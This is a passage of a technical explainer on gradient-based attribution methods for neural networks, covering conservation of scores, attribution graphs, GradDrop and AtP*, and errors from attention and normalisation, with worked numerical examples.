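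Dividing every score by the degree would correct the overcount if all routes had the same degree, but the residual stream adds together routes of different degrees. For example, a layer that adds its output to its input, such as y = x + x², has a value of 2 and a score of 3 at x = 1, and a value of 12 and a score of 21 at x = 3. Stacking two such layers, starting from x = 1, gives a value of 6 and a score of 15. The score is 1.5, 1.75 and 2.5 times the value in these three cases, so no single divisor corrects them all. Arora and colleagues note that the score of every path through a gated MLP doubles, while the score of a path that skips the MLP does not. The error therefore changes the relative sizes of the scores as well as their total.

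*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) finds where the total changes by examining one component at a time. It scores the component's inputs and outputs for their effect on the network's output, then compares the sum of the input scores with the sum of the output scores. If the two sums match at every component, the scores of the network's inputs sum to the network's output. The network's input scores can also sum to its output when some components don't match, because errors can cancel. For example, y = √(x₁x₂) has degree 1, so the scores of x₁ and x₂ sum to y, even though the product doubles the total and the square root halves it.

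Ali and colleagues also summed gradient × input scores in two trained transformers, one that classified the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and one that recognised handwritten digits (MNIST). The totals were far from the models' outputs, and for the digit model they were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. The main causes were attention and LayerNorm. After the researchers changed how gradients pass through both, the totals followed the outputs much more closely. They thought biases in the linear layers probably explained the small remaining gaps.

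### Giving biases their own scores

Instead of treating biases as an error, one can give them scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, do this with an exact decomposition for ReLU networks:

f(x; b) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

The first term is the sum of the ordinary scores, and the second is the sum of every bias in the network times the gradient of the output with respect to that bias. Multiplying the inputs and all the biases by t multiplies every layer's output by t, so the network is homogeneous of degree 1 in the inputs and biases together, and the decomposition follows from Euler's theorem.

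If h = ReLU(2x − 1), y = 3h + 2 and x = 1, then h = 1 and y = 5. The input's score is 1 × 6 = 6. The first bias reaches the output through a weight of 3, so its score is −1 × 3 = −3. The second bias has a score of 2. The three scores sum to 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, which equals y.

For other activation functions, Srinivas and Fleuret draw the tangent at the actual input z and treat its intercept as an "implicit bias". For SiLU at z = 1, this splits the value of 0.73 into a score of 0.93 and an implicit bias of −0.20. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), it gives two scores of 1 and an implicit bias of −1. The scores and the implicit bias always add up to the node's value, because the implicit bias is whatever remains after subtracting the scores. Unlike a true bias, it changes with the input. A large implicit bias shows that the scores do not account for the node's value, but not which inputs should make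 up the difference.

The decomposition can also assign the whole output to a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret apply it to the saturated function discussed earlier, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 2. The bias outside the ReLU gets a score of 1, while the bias inside it and the input both get 0. These scores sum to the output, and Srinivas and Fleuret prefer them to scores that depend on a choice of baseline. However, the scores do not help a reader who wants to know what x does, because x still gets a score of zero.

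The scores in their best-performing image maps do not add up to the classifier's output. The method takes absolute values of the input and bias scores and rescales each part before combining them, which discards the signs that the sum needs. On ImageNet, blacking out the pixels that this map ranked lowest changed a classifier's output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by integrated gradients or plain gradients. A version without absolute values worked better on a task that depended on signs, which was to turn an image of an 8 into a 3 by removing pixels.

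### Accurate scores that do not sum, and sums that hide errors

The product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) shows that scores can be accurate without conservation, that is, without summing to the output. Each input has a score of 1, which equals the true effect of removing it, because setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the two scores sum to 2. Halving both would make them sum to the output, but each score would then be half the true effect.

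The true effects do not sum to the output here, so activation patching would also give a total of 2. When inputs are redundant, the total can instead be too small, as in the earlier example of min(1, x₁ + x₂), where the separate effects sum to 0 but the output is 1. One-at-a-time effects are guaranteed to sum to the output only when the inputs do not interact. When the effects do not sum to the output, no estimate that matches them can do so either.

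Rescaling scores to the correct total can make some of them less accurate. In the ReLU example with a bias, the scores are 4 and 1 and the output is 2. Multiplying both scores by 2/5 gives 1.6 and 0.4, which add up to the output. The true effects of removing the inputs individually are 2 and 1, so rescaling brings the first score closer to its true effect but makes the second, which was exact, too small.

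Rescaling scores so that they add up can even reverse a score's meaning. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that scores through a skip connection, where a layer's output is added to the residual stream, can sum correctly and still be very large. If the two branches contribute u = 101 and v = −100, their scores are those same values, which sum to 1. Chefer and colleagues regard this as a numerical instability, so they divide the total between the branches in proportion to the absolute sizes of their scores. This gives u a score of 101/201, or about 0.502, and v about 0.498. The score for v is now positive, although removing v would raise the output from 1 to 101.

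In this example, the original scores were exact and satisfied conservation, but they did not work as ordinary shares because one source supplied 10,100% of the node's value. Contributions can be read as percentages only if they satisfy conservation and do not cancel.

Conservation also doesn't determine how credit is divided, since it imposes only one equation on any number of scores. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) illustrates this with the product abc. A rule that splits credit equally at each multiplication always conserves, but its scores depend on where the brackets are placed, even though the function and inputs are the same. The factors a and b get a quarter each and c gets half if the product is computed as (ab)c. If it is computed as a(bc), a gets half and the others get a quarter each.

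For factors greater than 1, the paper proves that only one continuous rule for dividing credit makes the credits sum to the product, treats the factors symmetrically and gives the same result however the factors are grouped. This rule divides credit in proportion to the factors' logarithms. For 2 × 8 = 16, it gives 4 to the first factor and 12 to the second, whereas an equal split gives 8 to each. Setting either factor to zero would reduce the product by the full 16.

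### One test for both properties

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) treats accuracy and conservation as the two extremes of a property called sensitivity-n. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n inputs, their scores sum to the change in output when all n are set to zero together. This means that each individual score is accurate when n = 1, and that the scores are conserved relative to a zero baseline when n is the total number of inputs.

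They compared gradient × input with occlusion (zero ablation of one input at a time), integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output's value backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. DeepLIFT works similarly but uses differences from reference values.

They proved that none of the five methods satisfies sensitivity-n for every n unless the model is linear on the task. Take the product x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1, so n = 1 requires each score to be 1. Setting both to zero also lowers the output by 1, so n = 2 requires the scores to sum to 1. No scores meet both requirements, because one number per input cannot describe an effect that depends on which other inputs are present.

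LRP and DeepLIFT both amount to gradient × input with a different slope at each activation function. Gradient × input uses the tangent slope f′(z), LRP uses f(z)/z, the slope of a line from the origin, and DeepLIFT uses the slope of a line from the reference value. For SiLU at z = 1, the tangent slope is 0.93. LRP's slope is 0.73, as is DeepLIFT's with a zero reference, and multiplying this slope by z gives SiLU's exact output. For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals f′(z), so LRP and gradient × input give identical scores in ReLU networks. If the network also has no biases, DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives the same scores.

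DeepLIFT's version of conservation also fails for products. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1) the output is 1, but with a zero reference each input receives a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2.

Experiments on image and text classifiers used 100 random sets of n inputs for each of several values of n, and measured the correlation between the summed scores and the actual change in output when those inputs were removed. Occlusion did best for single inputs, where it is exact by construction, and its correlation fell steadily as n grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT captured the joint effects of large sets better. In one small digit classifier with tanh activations, gradient × input behaved more like occlusion than the other gradient methods did. In Inception V3, a much larger image model, all the gradient methods often got the sign of the effect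 wrong. On a shallow, nearly linear text classifier, all the methods agreed and were accurate for almost every n.

### Whether to require conservation

Conservation is worth requiring when the graph is meant to show how much each part contributed to a value. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments that grow into a final capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the scores are $105,000 and $10,000, which sum to the final $115,000. The first investment produced 91% of the money, although another dollar would earn far more in the second. A percentage like this is correct only if the scores sum to the true total. Similarly, adding up the scores of the deleted edges shows how much a pruned graph leaves out only if the full set of edges conserves.

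Conservation also rules out certain errors. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that if only one input differs from its baseline, a conserving method must give that input the entire change in output, so it cannot give a score of zero to a saturated input that matters. Gradient × input can make this error because it does not conserve in general. Checking whether the scores add up takes almost no extra computation, and a failure is a useful warning. A component-by-component test like that of Ali and colleagues can then locate the cause, such as a gate that doubles some routes and leaves others unchanged.

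The argument against is that a correct total guarantees little about the separate scores, and forcing one can remove information. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a conflict exists even for functions made of linear pieces. One would like the scores to depend only on the linear piece that contains the input, as the plain gradient does. But a piece with D inputs has D weights and a bias, and D scores cannot encode D + 1 numbers. Two pieces with different outputs can therefore receive the same scores, so the scores and the input together do not determine the output. (In networks without biases, this conflict disappears.)

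Their example is a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1.5, 1.5), its value is 6. Integrated gradients from zero gives scores of 2.5 and 3.5, which makes x₂ look more important, even though the output there is three times as sensitive to x₁. At (4, 4), on the same linear piece, it gives 10 and 6, which reverses the order. Gradient × input gives 4.5 and 1.5 at the first point, which also sum to 6 but rank x₁ higher. Neither method captures the effect of setting either input to zero, which would remove all 6 because the function would drop to its zero region.

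For choosing which nodes to patch, an accurate ranking matters more than an accurate sum. On the digit model whose sums were almost anticorrelated with its outputs, Ali and colleagues added image regions in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the correct digit rose. Ordinary gradient × input scored almost as well as their nearly conserving method (0.942 against 0.948), and a random order scored 0.324. The gap was wider on film reviews (0.847 against 0.908), where the ordinary sums were also poor. The paper on hyperbolic networks reports a case where a rule designed to conserve did worse than gradient × input. It removed the top-ranked pixels from CIFAR-10 images and measured how much the model's confidence fell, with a higher score meaning a larger fall. The conserving rule scored 0.637, below both random removal (0.664) and gradient × input (0.703), but it did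 best on the reverse test, which keeps only the top-ranked pixels.

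## Direct edges and effects that travel through several steps

The weight on an edge from a to b depends on which routes between them the derivative includes. A direct effect passes through no other node in the graph, while a total effect combines every route. The two can differ widely even in a linear network, where there is no first-order error.

### One edge or every route

Suppose x = 10, a second node computes h = −0.9x, and the output is y = x + h. Then h = −9 and y = 1. An ordinary backward pass gives ∂y/∂x = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the total effect of x is 10 × 0.1 = 1, or 0.1x in general. To isolate the direct edge, a researcher stops the gradient at h. The forward pass still computes h = −9, but the backward pass treats it as a constant. The derivative becomes 1, so the edge from x to y has weight 10, or x in general.

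Each number predicts the result of a different intervention. Setting x to zero and letting h respond lowers y from 1 to 0. Setting x to zero while holding h at −9 lowers y from 1 to −9, a drop of 10. Activation patching lets everything downstream respond, so it measures the total effect. Kramár and colleagues use the total effect as their standard, but they acknowledge that it is small for a node when later components compensate for its removal, as h does here.

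Direct edges suit a graph better because they can satisfy conservation. The edges entering y are 10 from x and −9 from h, which sum to 1. The total effects of x and h are 1 and −9, which sum to −8 because both include the route from x through h.

In a transformer, a direct edge can skip many layers, because every component reads from a residual stream that all earlier components have written to. To isolate the direct effect, the researcher must either stop the gradient at every node in between or compute the total effect and subtract the effects of the indirect routes, as David does in a post on the online forum LessWrong. If nodes A, B, C and D are in successive layers, isolating the edge from A to D means subtracting the effects along A→B→D, A→C→D and A→B→C→D. The number of routes, including the direct one, doubles with each layer in between, so ten intermediate layers give 1,024 routes.

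Whether an effect is direct also depends on which nodes the graph contains. If h is not a node, the route through h becomes part of the edge from x to y, and the weight of that edge falls from 10 to 1. Two graphs of the same network on the same input can therefore both be correct and still have very different weights for the edge between the same two nodes.

Direct effects on the output are easy to compute for every node, but they miss most of the computation. A language model predicts the next token from the last position, so a node at an earlier position has no direct effect on the prediction. It can affect the prediction only through attention heads and whatever follows them, so finding such nodes requires following paths.

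### Combining edges into paths

By the chain rule, derivatives multiply along a path. Edge weights do not, because each one also contains the activation of its source. For a path from a through b to c, the weights are w(a→b) = a · ∂b/∂a and w(b→c) = b · ∂c/∂b. The path's contribution to c is

a · ∂b/∂a · ∂c/∂b = w(a→b) · w(b→c) / b

In the example, the path from x through h contributes (−9) × (−9) / (−9) = −9. Adding the direct edge of 10 gives the total effect of 1. Without the division, the path would seem to contribute 81.

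The ratio w(a→b)/b is the fraction of b that comes from a, and the formula credits a with that fraction of b's effect on c. This works only if the fractions entering b sum to 1. Let b = a₁a₂ with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, and let c = b + d with d = 4, so that b = 6 and c = 10. Both edges into b have a weight of 6, and so does the edge from b to c. Each path through b then contributes 6 × 6 / 6 = 6, for a total of 12, although b adds only 6 to c. Because conservation fails at b, every contribution routed through b is doubled, while d's contribution is unchanged. The edges entering c have weights of 6 and 4, which correctly sum to 10, so checking only those edges would miss the error.

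The formula fails when b is zero. Let b = u − v with u = v = 5, and let c = 3b. The derivatives give u a contribution of 15 and v a contribution of −15, and removing v would in fact raise c by 15. But the edge from b to c has a weight of 0 because b is 0, so a graph of edge weights shows no effect passing through b.

This matters when a model's answer depends on something staying inactive. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that activate for a well-known person suppress "can't answer" features, which would otherwise lead the model to decline a question. The paper's attribution graphs show only active features, so by default they omit the suppressed ones. The researchers found these by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were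 active in at least one prompt of each pair.

### What disappears with a missing node

Pruning a node from a finished graph can make the remaining edges misleading, even when each of them was exact. If a researcher computes the direct edges of the example and then prunes h, the only remaining edge has weight 10, although the output is 1. Pruning has removed the route through h, which carried −9. If h had never been a node, the edge from x would have included that route and had the correct total of 1.

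A path can end early even when nothing has been pruned. Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from transcoder features, which only approximate the output of the model's MLP layers. They add the missing part of the output as an "error node", which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to it ends there. In one test, the model refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the features behind the refusal back to their source.

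Longer chains are more likely to have such gaps. When a transcoder has separate features for each layer, a single idea often appears as a chain of similar features, each activating the next. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features. If the transcoder lacks one of these features, the chain breaks, and tracing back from the output no longer reveals anything before the gap.

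A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to the outputs of many layers, reduces this risk. It collapsed the Copenhagen chain into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can leave out real structure. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction.

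### How Anthropic's graphs measure influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues need a way to decide which nodes matter to the output through paths of any length. They calculate the influence of each node in four steps:

1. Put the direct edge weights in a matrix with one row for each target and one column for each source.
2. Replace every weight by its absolute value.
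3. Divide each row by its sum, so that the inputs to every node sum to 1. Call the result A.
4. Compute B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.

An entry of A² is the sum of the strengths of all two-step paths between a pair of nodes, an entry of A³ is the same sum for three-step paths, and so on. The series ends because the graph has no loops. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output token's row of B. For several output tokens, it is the average of the node's entries in their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

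Like the division by b in the path formula, step 3 turns each weight into a fraction of its target, but it divides by the sum of the absolute input weights instead of the node's value. In the example, the inputs to y from x and h have absolute weights of 10 and 9, which become 10/19 and 9/19. The only input to h is x, so its fraction is 1. The influence of x on y is therefore 10/19 + 1 × 9/19 = 1, and the influence of h on y is 9/19, or about 0.47.

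These numbers would be the same if h were +0.9x, even though the two routes would reinforce each other and y would be 19 instead of 1. Influence measures how much passes through a node before anything cancels, so it cannot distinguish a node that drives the output from one that mostly offsets another. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values, but in this example that would remove h from the calculation.

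Normalising also hides failures of conservation, because the fractions always sum to 1, whether or not the inputs account for the node's value. The two inputs to the product b = a₁a₂ had weights of 6 each, which sum to twice the correct total. After step 3 they are one half each, and the excess is no longer visible. If a node has a value of 10, of which a bias supplies 8 and two inputs supply 1 each, the inputs again receive one half each.

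Pruning uses these scores. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and all but about one in 500 edges. On one prompt about an acronym, the default threshold kept 55 nodes, and a 95% threshold kept 236. The "completeness" score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, was 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the larger one.

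A high completeness score does not guarantee that one can trace the computation back to the prompt. On another prompt, graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78. But the share of influence that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes was 0.61 for the cross-layer graph and 0.37 for the per-layer graph.

Losses that compound along a path would produce this pattern. If every node received 80% of its input from known sources, a two-step path would keep 64% of the influence and a four-step path 41%.

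As a check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. A feature's influence predicted the effect on the output better than its direct edge to the output did. Between pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the ablation effect. This supports using influence to choose nodes. It does not test whether a path raises or lowers its target, because the comparison used absolute changes and kept attention patterns fixed.

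### Graphs of parameter subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs with stopped gradients for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix that reads its input along one direction and writes its output along another, so its activation is a single number, the input's projection onto the reading direction. A separately trained network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance at every token, on a scale from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed in full).

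The edge weight from subcomponent c′ to subcomponent c is

attr(c′ → c) = (∂a_c/∂a_c′)* · a_c′ · g_c′

where a is an activation, g is the causal importance, and the star means that gradients stop at every subcomponent except the source. If the source has an activation of 2 and an importance of 0.5, and the stopped derivative is 3, the weight is 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.

An edge's accuracy depends on its target. Subcomponents of the query, key and value matrices, and of the first matrix in an MLP layer, read the residual stream directly, so only normalisation makes their edges non-linear. Edges into an MLP's second matrix pass through its neurons, and edges into an attention layer's output matrix pass through the attention calculation. The formula approximates each of these steps by its slope at one point.

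To summarise an edge over a dataset, Bushnaq and colleagues add its weights over all tokens and all valid pairs of positions. They divide the sum by the source's total causal importance, which gives an average per occurrence, and by the root mean square of the target's activation. Because the weights are signed, they can cancel. If a source contributes +3 to a target on one token and −3 on another, the total is 0 even though the edge was strong both times.

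They therefore also compute a version that differentiates the target's absolute value, which multiplies each weight by the sign of the target's activation. If the target was positive on the first token and negative on the second, the two weights now sum to 6. A source that strengthens its target on one token and weakens it on another can still have a total of zero, so this version does not fully capture the total magnitude of influence regardless of sign, although they describe it that way.

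### The princess and her crown

Their first case study uses the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents are active on a typical prompt, so they look for a smaller set that matters for this one prediction. They optimise new causal importances for the prompt, using an objective that rewards low values as long as "her" stays likely, and keep the subcomponents whose importance remains above zero.

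The result depends on how this search treats the other subcomponents. In the simplest version, the program completely removes every unimportant subcomponent, leaving six that form two paths. One path carries gender information from "princess" through attention in layer 3. The other starts at "lost" and passes through the MLP in layer 2, which raises the probability of pronouns. With only these six, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. The same six produce "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

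The explanation fails a stricter test. If a subcomponent is unimportant, keeping any amount of it should be harmless, whatever happens to the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues test this with adversarial masking, in which an optimiser chooses how much of each unimportant subcomponent to keep so as to do the most damage. Four steps of this search drive the probability of "her" below 0.0005. The six subcomponents can produce the word when everything else is absent, but they do not stop other pathways from producing different words.

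When the researchers include adversarial masking in the search itself, the graph grows to 150 subcomponents. The two paths are still its strongest, so the small graph contained real parts of the computation. Ablating the subcomponent with the largest edge to "her" changes the full model's top prediction to "his". Under the same adversarial test, the larger graph gives "her" a probability of 0.443, far above the six-node graph's but still below the full model's 0.586.

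The companion sentence, "The prince lost his crown", also yields a graph of six subcomponents. When the model runs the princess sentence with only those six, it produces "his". The researchers infer that the male pronoun may be the default unless something contradicts it.

A second case study shows that a small graph can be misleading about a whole layer's importance. On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Ablating the graph's layer 1 attention outputs from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so the layer is essential. Removing the same subcomponents from the graph lowers the probability to 0.021 under adversarial masking, which agrees with the full model, but leaves it near 1 if all unimportant subcomponents are absent.

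In the adversarial test, an optimiser can exploit random noise in parts of the model that play no real role, making those parts look important. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by letting the optimiser alter only subcomponents that were active on the prompt, but they say they do not know how much robustness a faithful explanation needs.

### What an edge weight cannot express

Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that the edge scores are local, so they hold for one prompt and may change on another. Each score also reduces a relationship to one number, so an edge weight of 3 could describe a target that rises steadily with its source, one that has just crossed a threshold, or one that responds only while a third subcomponent is active.

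An attribution graph alone is therefore not enough to compute the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish attribution graphs from computational graphs, which specify how to compute each node's value from its inputs. Their graphs trace the flow of information, and they describe their explanations of the model's behaviour as incomplete.

Replacing edge weights with functions would be easier if few subcomponents interacted. The researchers roughly estimated these interactions in the first matrix of each MLP layer, based on how often two subcomponents are important on the same tokens and how strongly they feed the same neurons. In layer 0, most pairs interacted much less than a subcomponent did with itself. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost all the others. Layer 1 had many more strong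 interactions. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the estimate does not measure whether an interaction affects the output.

### When direct and indirect effects cancel

Direct edges represent opposing routes separately, but attribution patching adds them together. If the two routes between x and h contribute 10 and −9, their sum is 1. Overestimating the second route's magnitude by 10% shrinks the estimate to 0.1, as in the earlier example of cancellation.

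Kramár and colleagues address this with a method called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes every path that passes through the layer and keeps the rest. If Î_ℓ is the estimate with layer ℓ dropped, the new score for one pair of prompts is

1/(L − 1) · Σ_ℓ |Î_ℓ|

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the separate estimates from cancelling. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the node's own layer always gives zero.

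Suppose the model has 24 layers and the node's indirect effect passes through only one of them. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 10. Dropping the node's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 leaves the faulty estimate of 0.1. The score is (10 + 22 × 0.1)/23, or about 0.53. This is about half the true effect but five times the original estimate, so it may move the node far enough up the list for someone to patch it. A node whose routes really do cancel almost completely would also move up, leading to an unnecessary patch.

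In Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking for a city's country, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most underrated neurons. To check that cancellation was responsible, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios for three of these neurons were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes that had any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well, since a direct effect can exceed the total only if other routes partly cancel it. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect routes, which this ratio does not measure.

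GradDrop's benefit is limited, and it requires L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. For attention nodes on the same prompt, most of the improvement came from a separate correction to queries and keys. Cancellation also depends heavily on the prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs removes much of the problem. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for single pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons when averaging over a larger set.

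### A graph that did not explain GPT-2 Small

Correct edges can still fail to form an explanation. David tested this by replicating Marks and colleagues' 2024 algorithm, which uses gradients to connect sparse autoencoder features. The aim was to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 Small, with each step back through the graph adding to the explanation.

David examined the highest-scoring feature for each of five prompts. For two prompts, the feature promoted the token that the model ranked first, which was a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", which the model continues with "hello", the highest-scoring feature seemed to concern computer code.

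Tracing back from the two successful features did not help. For each, David listed the feature that affected it most strongly in each of the three upstream sublayers. Two had no clear meaning, and the third responded to casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear ones were the same for both prompts, although a parenthesis and a line from *Hamlet* have little in common. David concluded that features fitted separately at each layer cannot be combined into full explanations, and that features spanning several layers, like those of Ameisen and colleagues, are probably necessary.

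Five prompts are a small sample, and the standard was strict. For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted various surnames that follow "Michael", which did not count as predicting "Jordan". But the method had recovered a known chain of features for words beginning with C in an earlier check, so the result is still a useful warning that a graph can contain recognisable pieces without explaining the prediction.

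The evidence for the proposed remedy is weaker. Unlike David's autoencoders, cross-layer transcoders have features that span layers. They also replace the MLP's computation, so edges no longer have to pass through its neurons. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences, and Ameisen and colleagues report that single-layer transcoders, and even ordinary neurons, can still produce useful graphs.

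## Attention and normalisation as sources of error

The attention softmax and the normalisation layers both divide by a quantity that depends on every input, so changing one input also changes how much the others contribute. The gradient includes these side effects only at their initial rate, which can rise or fall over the course of a patch. The side effects also break conservation in both layers.

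### What an attention head's scores add up to

Take one head at one position and follow a single entry of its output, o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. Here vⱼ is the same entry of the value vector at position j, and aⱼ is the attention weight on that position. The weights come from a softmax over the attention logits ℓⱼ, which are the scaled dot products of the query with each key. (These are different from the logits that the model outputs for tokens.)

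The derivative of o with respect to vⱼ is aⱼ, so each value's score is aⱼvⱼ. These scores sum to o, so attribution through the values satisfies conservation.

The attention logits add a second set of scores. Raising one logit raises the weight on its position and lowers the weights on all the others, so the output changes at the rate

∂o/∂ℓⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ − o)

Multiplying each rate by its logit and adding the results gives

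Σⱼ ℓⱼaⱼ(vⱼ − o) = Cov(ℓ, v)

which is the covariance of the logits and the values, with the attention weights as probabilities. It is positive if the positions with higher logits tend to have higher values, and negative if they tend to have lower ones.

Each attention logit is itself a product of the query and a key, so the doubling that affects gated MLPs appears here too. The query's score equals the covariance, and the keys' scores sum to the same covariance again, provided that the query and key matrices have no biases. Altogether, the scores sum to

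o + 2 Cov(ℓ, v)

Suppose two positions have attention logits of 2 and 0, which give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are 1 and 0, the output is 0.88 and the covariance is 0.21, so the scores sum to 1.30. If the values are 0 and 1, the output is 0.12 and the covariance is −0.21, so the scores sum to −0.30, which has the wrong sign.

Ali and colleagues prove this result for whole vectors, assuming that the logits and the token vectors both average to zero under the attention pattern. They don't need this assumption, because each of the two extra terms in their general formula already equals the covariance. They expect the covariance to be non-zero in practice, since a head computes its logits from the same token vectors that supply its values.

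The covariance is zero if all the logits are equal or all the values are equal, and it approaches zero as the head concentrates on a single position. With two positions, it peaks at 0.22 times the difference between the values, when the logits differ by about 1.5. A head that attends almost entirely to one position therefore nearly satisfies conservation, but its scores for queries and keys can still be extremely inaccurate.

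### Saturated attention

Suppose an attention head has two positions, with logits of 8 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. The weight on the first position is 0.9997, and so is the output. Removing the gap between the logits would lower both to 0.5, a change of about 0.5. The slope of the weight with respect to the gap is a(1 − a) = 0.000335, so the linear estimate of the change is 8 × 0.000335, or about 0.0027, which is more than 180 times smaller than the true change.

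Checking whether the scores add up to the output would not reveal the problem, because their total is within 0.6% of it. The value scores sum to 0.9997, and twice the covariance adds only 0.005.

The estimate can also be too large. If the logits start out equal, the slope is 0.25, and the estimated effect of introducing a gap of 8 is 2. This is four times the true change, and it is impossible because an attention weight cannot exceed 1. The same key can therefore look almost irrelevant or far more important than it is, depending on which of the two prompts supplies the gradient.

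Kramár and colleagues found signs of saturation in Pythia-12B. In one of their prompt pairs, the original prompt asked for Barcelona's country and the corrupted version asked for Beijing's. Many of the nodes that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys, and patching them often changed an attention weight substantially. Saturation would produce this combination of a small gradient and a large change in attention.

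### Recomputing the softmax

The softmax is a known formula that takes little computation, so there is no need to approximate it by a straight line. AtP*, the improved version of attribution patching that Kramár and colleagues propose, calculates the new attention pattern exactly and linearises only what follows. (AtP* also includes GradDrop, their method for effects that cancel.) For a query, the correction has three steps:

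1. Run the model on both prompts, storing the queries from the corrupted run and the keys and attention patterns from the clean run.
2. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys, and apply the softmax to get the patched weights aⱼ′.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the metric y with respect to that weight, and add the results: Σⱼ (aⱼ′ − aⱼ) · ∂y/∂aⱼ.

In the example with a gap of 8, a patch that removes the gap changes the attention weights by −0.50 and +0.50. If the metric is the head's output, the gradients with respect to those weights are the values, 1 and 0. The estimate is therefore −0.50, which is exact because the output is linear in the weights. In a full model, the gradient still linearises everything after the attention pattern, including any saturated softmax in a later layer.

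Keys are harder because each key affects the attention pattern at its own position and at every later one. Recomputing these patterns separately for each of T keys takes on the order of T³ operations. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the order of T² by using the fact that patching one key changes only one logit in each pattern. They add the change in that logit to the log-odds of its weight a, log(a/(1 − a)), and the other weights keep their proportions. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a patch lowers the first logit by 1.39. The odds of the first position fall from 1 to 1/4, so its weight becomes 0.2. The other two share the remaining 0.8 in the ratio 3 to 2, which gives 0.48 and 0.32.

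Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt, the correction greatly reduced the number of important attention nodes that the method ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues also tested it on 120 prompt pairs for the John-and-Mary task, in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For attention nodes, they recommend using the correction without GradDrop when averaging over a set of prompts.

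These results concern rankings, and Kramár and colleagues did not test whether the corrected estimates have the right size. The direction of patching may also matter, since AtP* did notably worse on the John-and-Mary task when they patched clean values into the corrupted run. They had no satisfactory explanation for this.

### Redistribution between similar positions

Exact recomputation does not help if another position can replace the one removed. Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. Removing either of the first two positions from the softmax moves all the attention to the other, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing both moves the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

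Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this redistribution "attention self-repair". They show why it makes the gradient small. If gⱼ is the gradient of the model's output z with respect to the weight aⱼ, then the gradient with respect to the logit is

∂z/∂ℓⱼ = aⱼ Σₖ aₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over all the other positions. Every term compares position j with a position that would gain or lose attention in its place. If the two contribute equally, gⱼ − gₖ is zero. If position k has almost no weight, aₖ is close to zero. When all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally, every term is therefore small.

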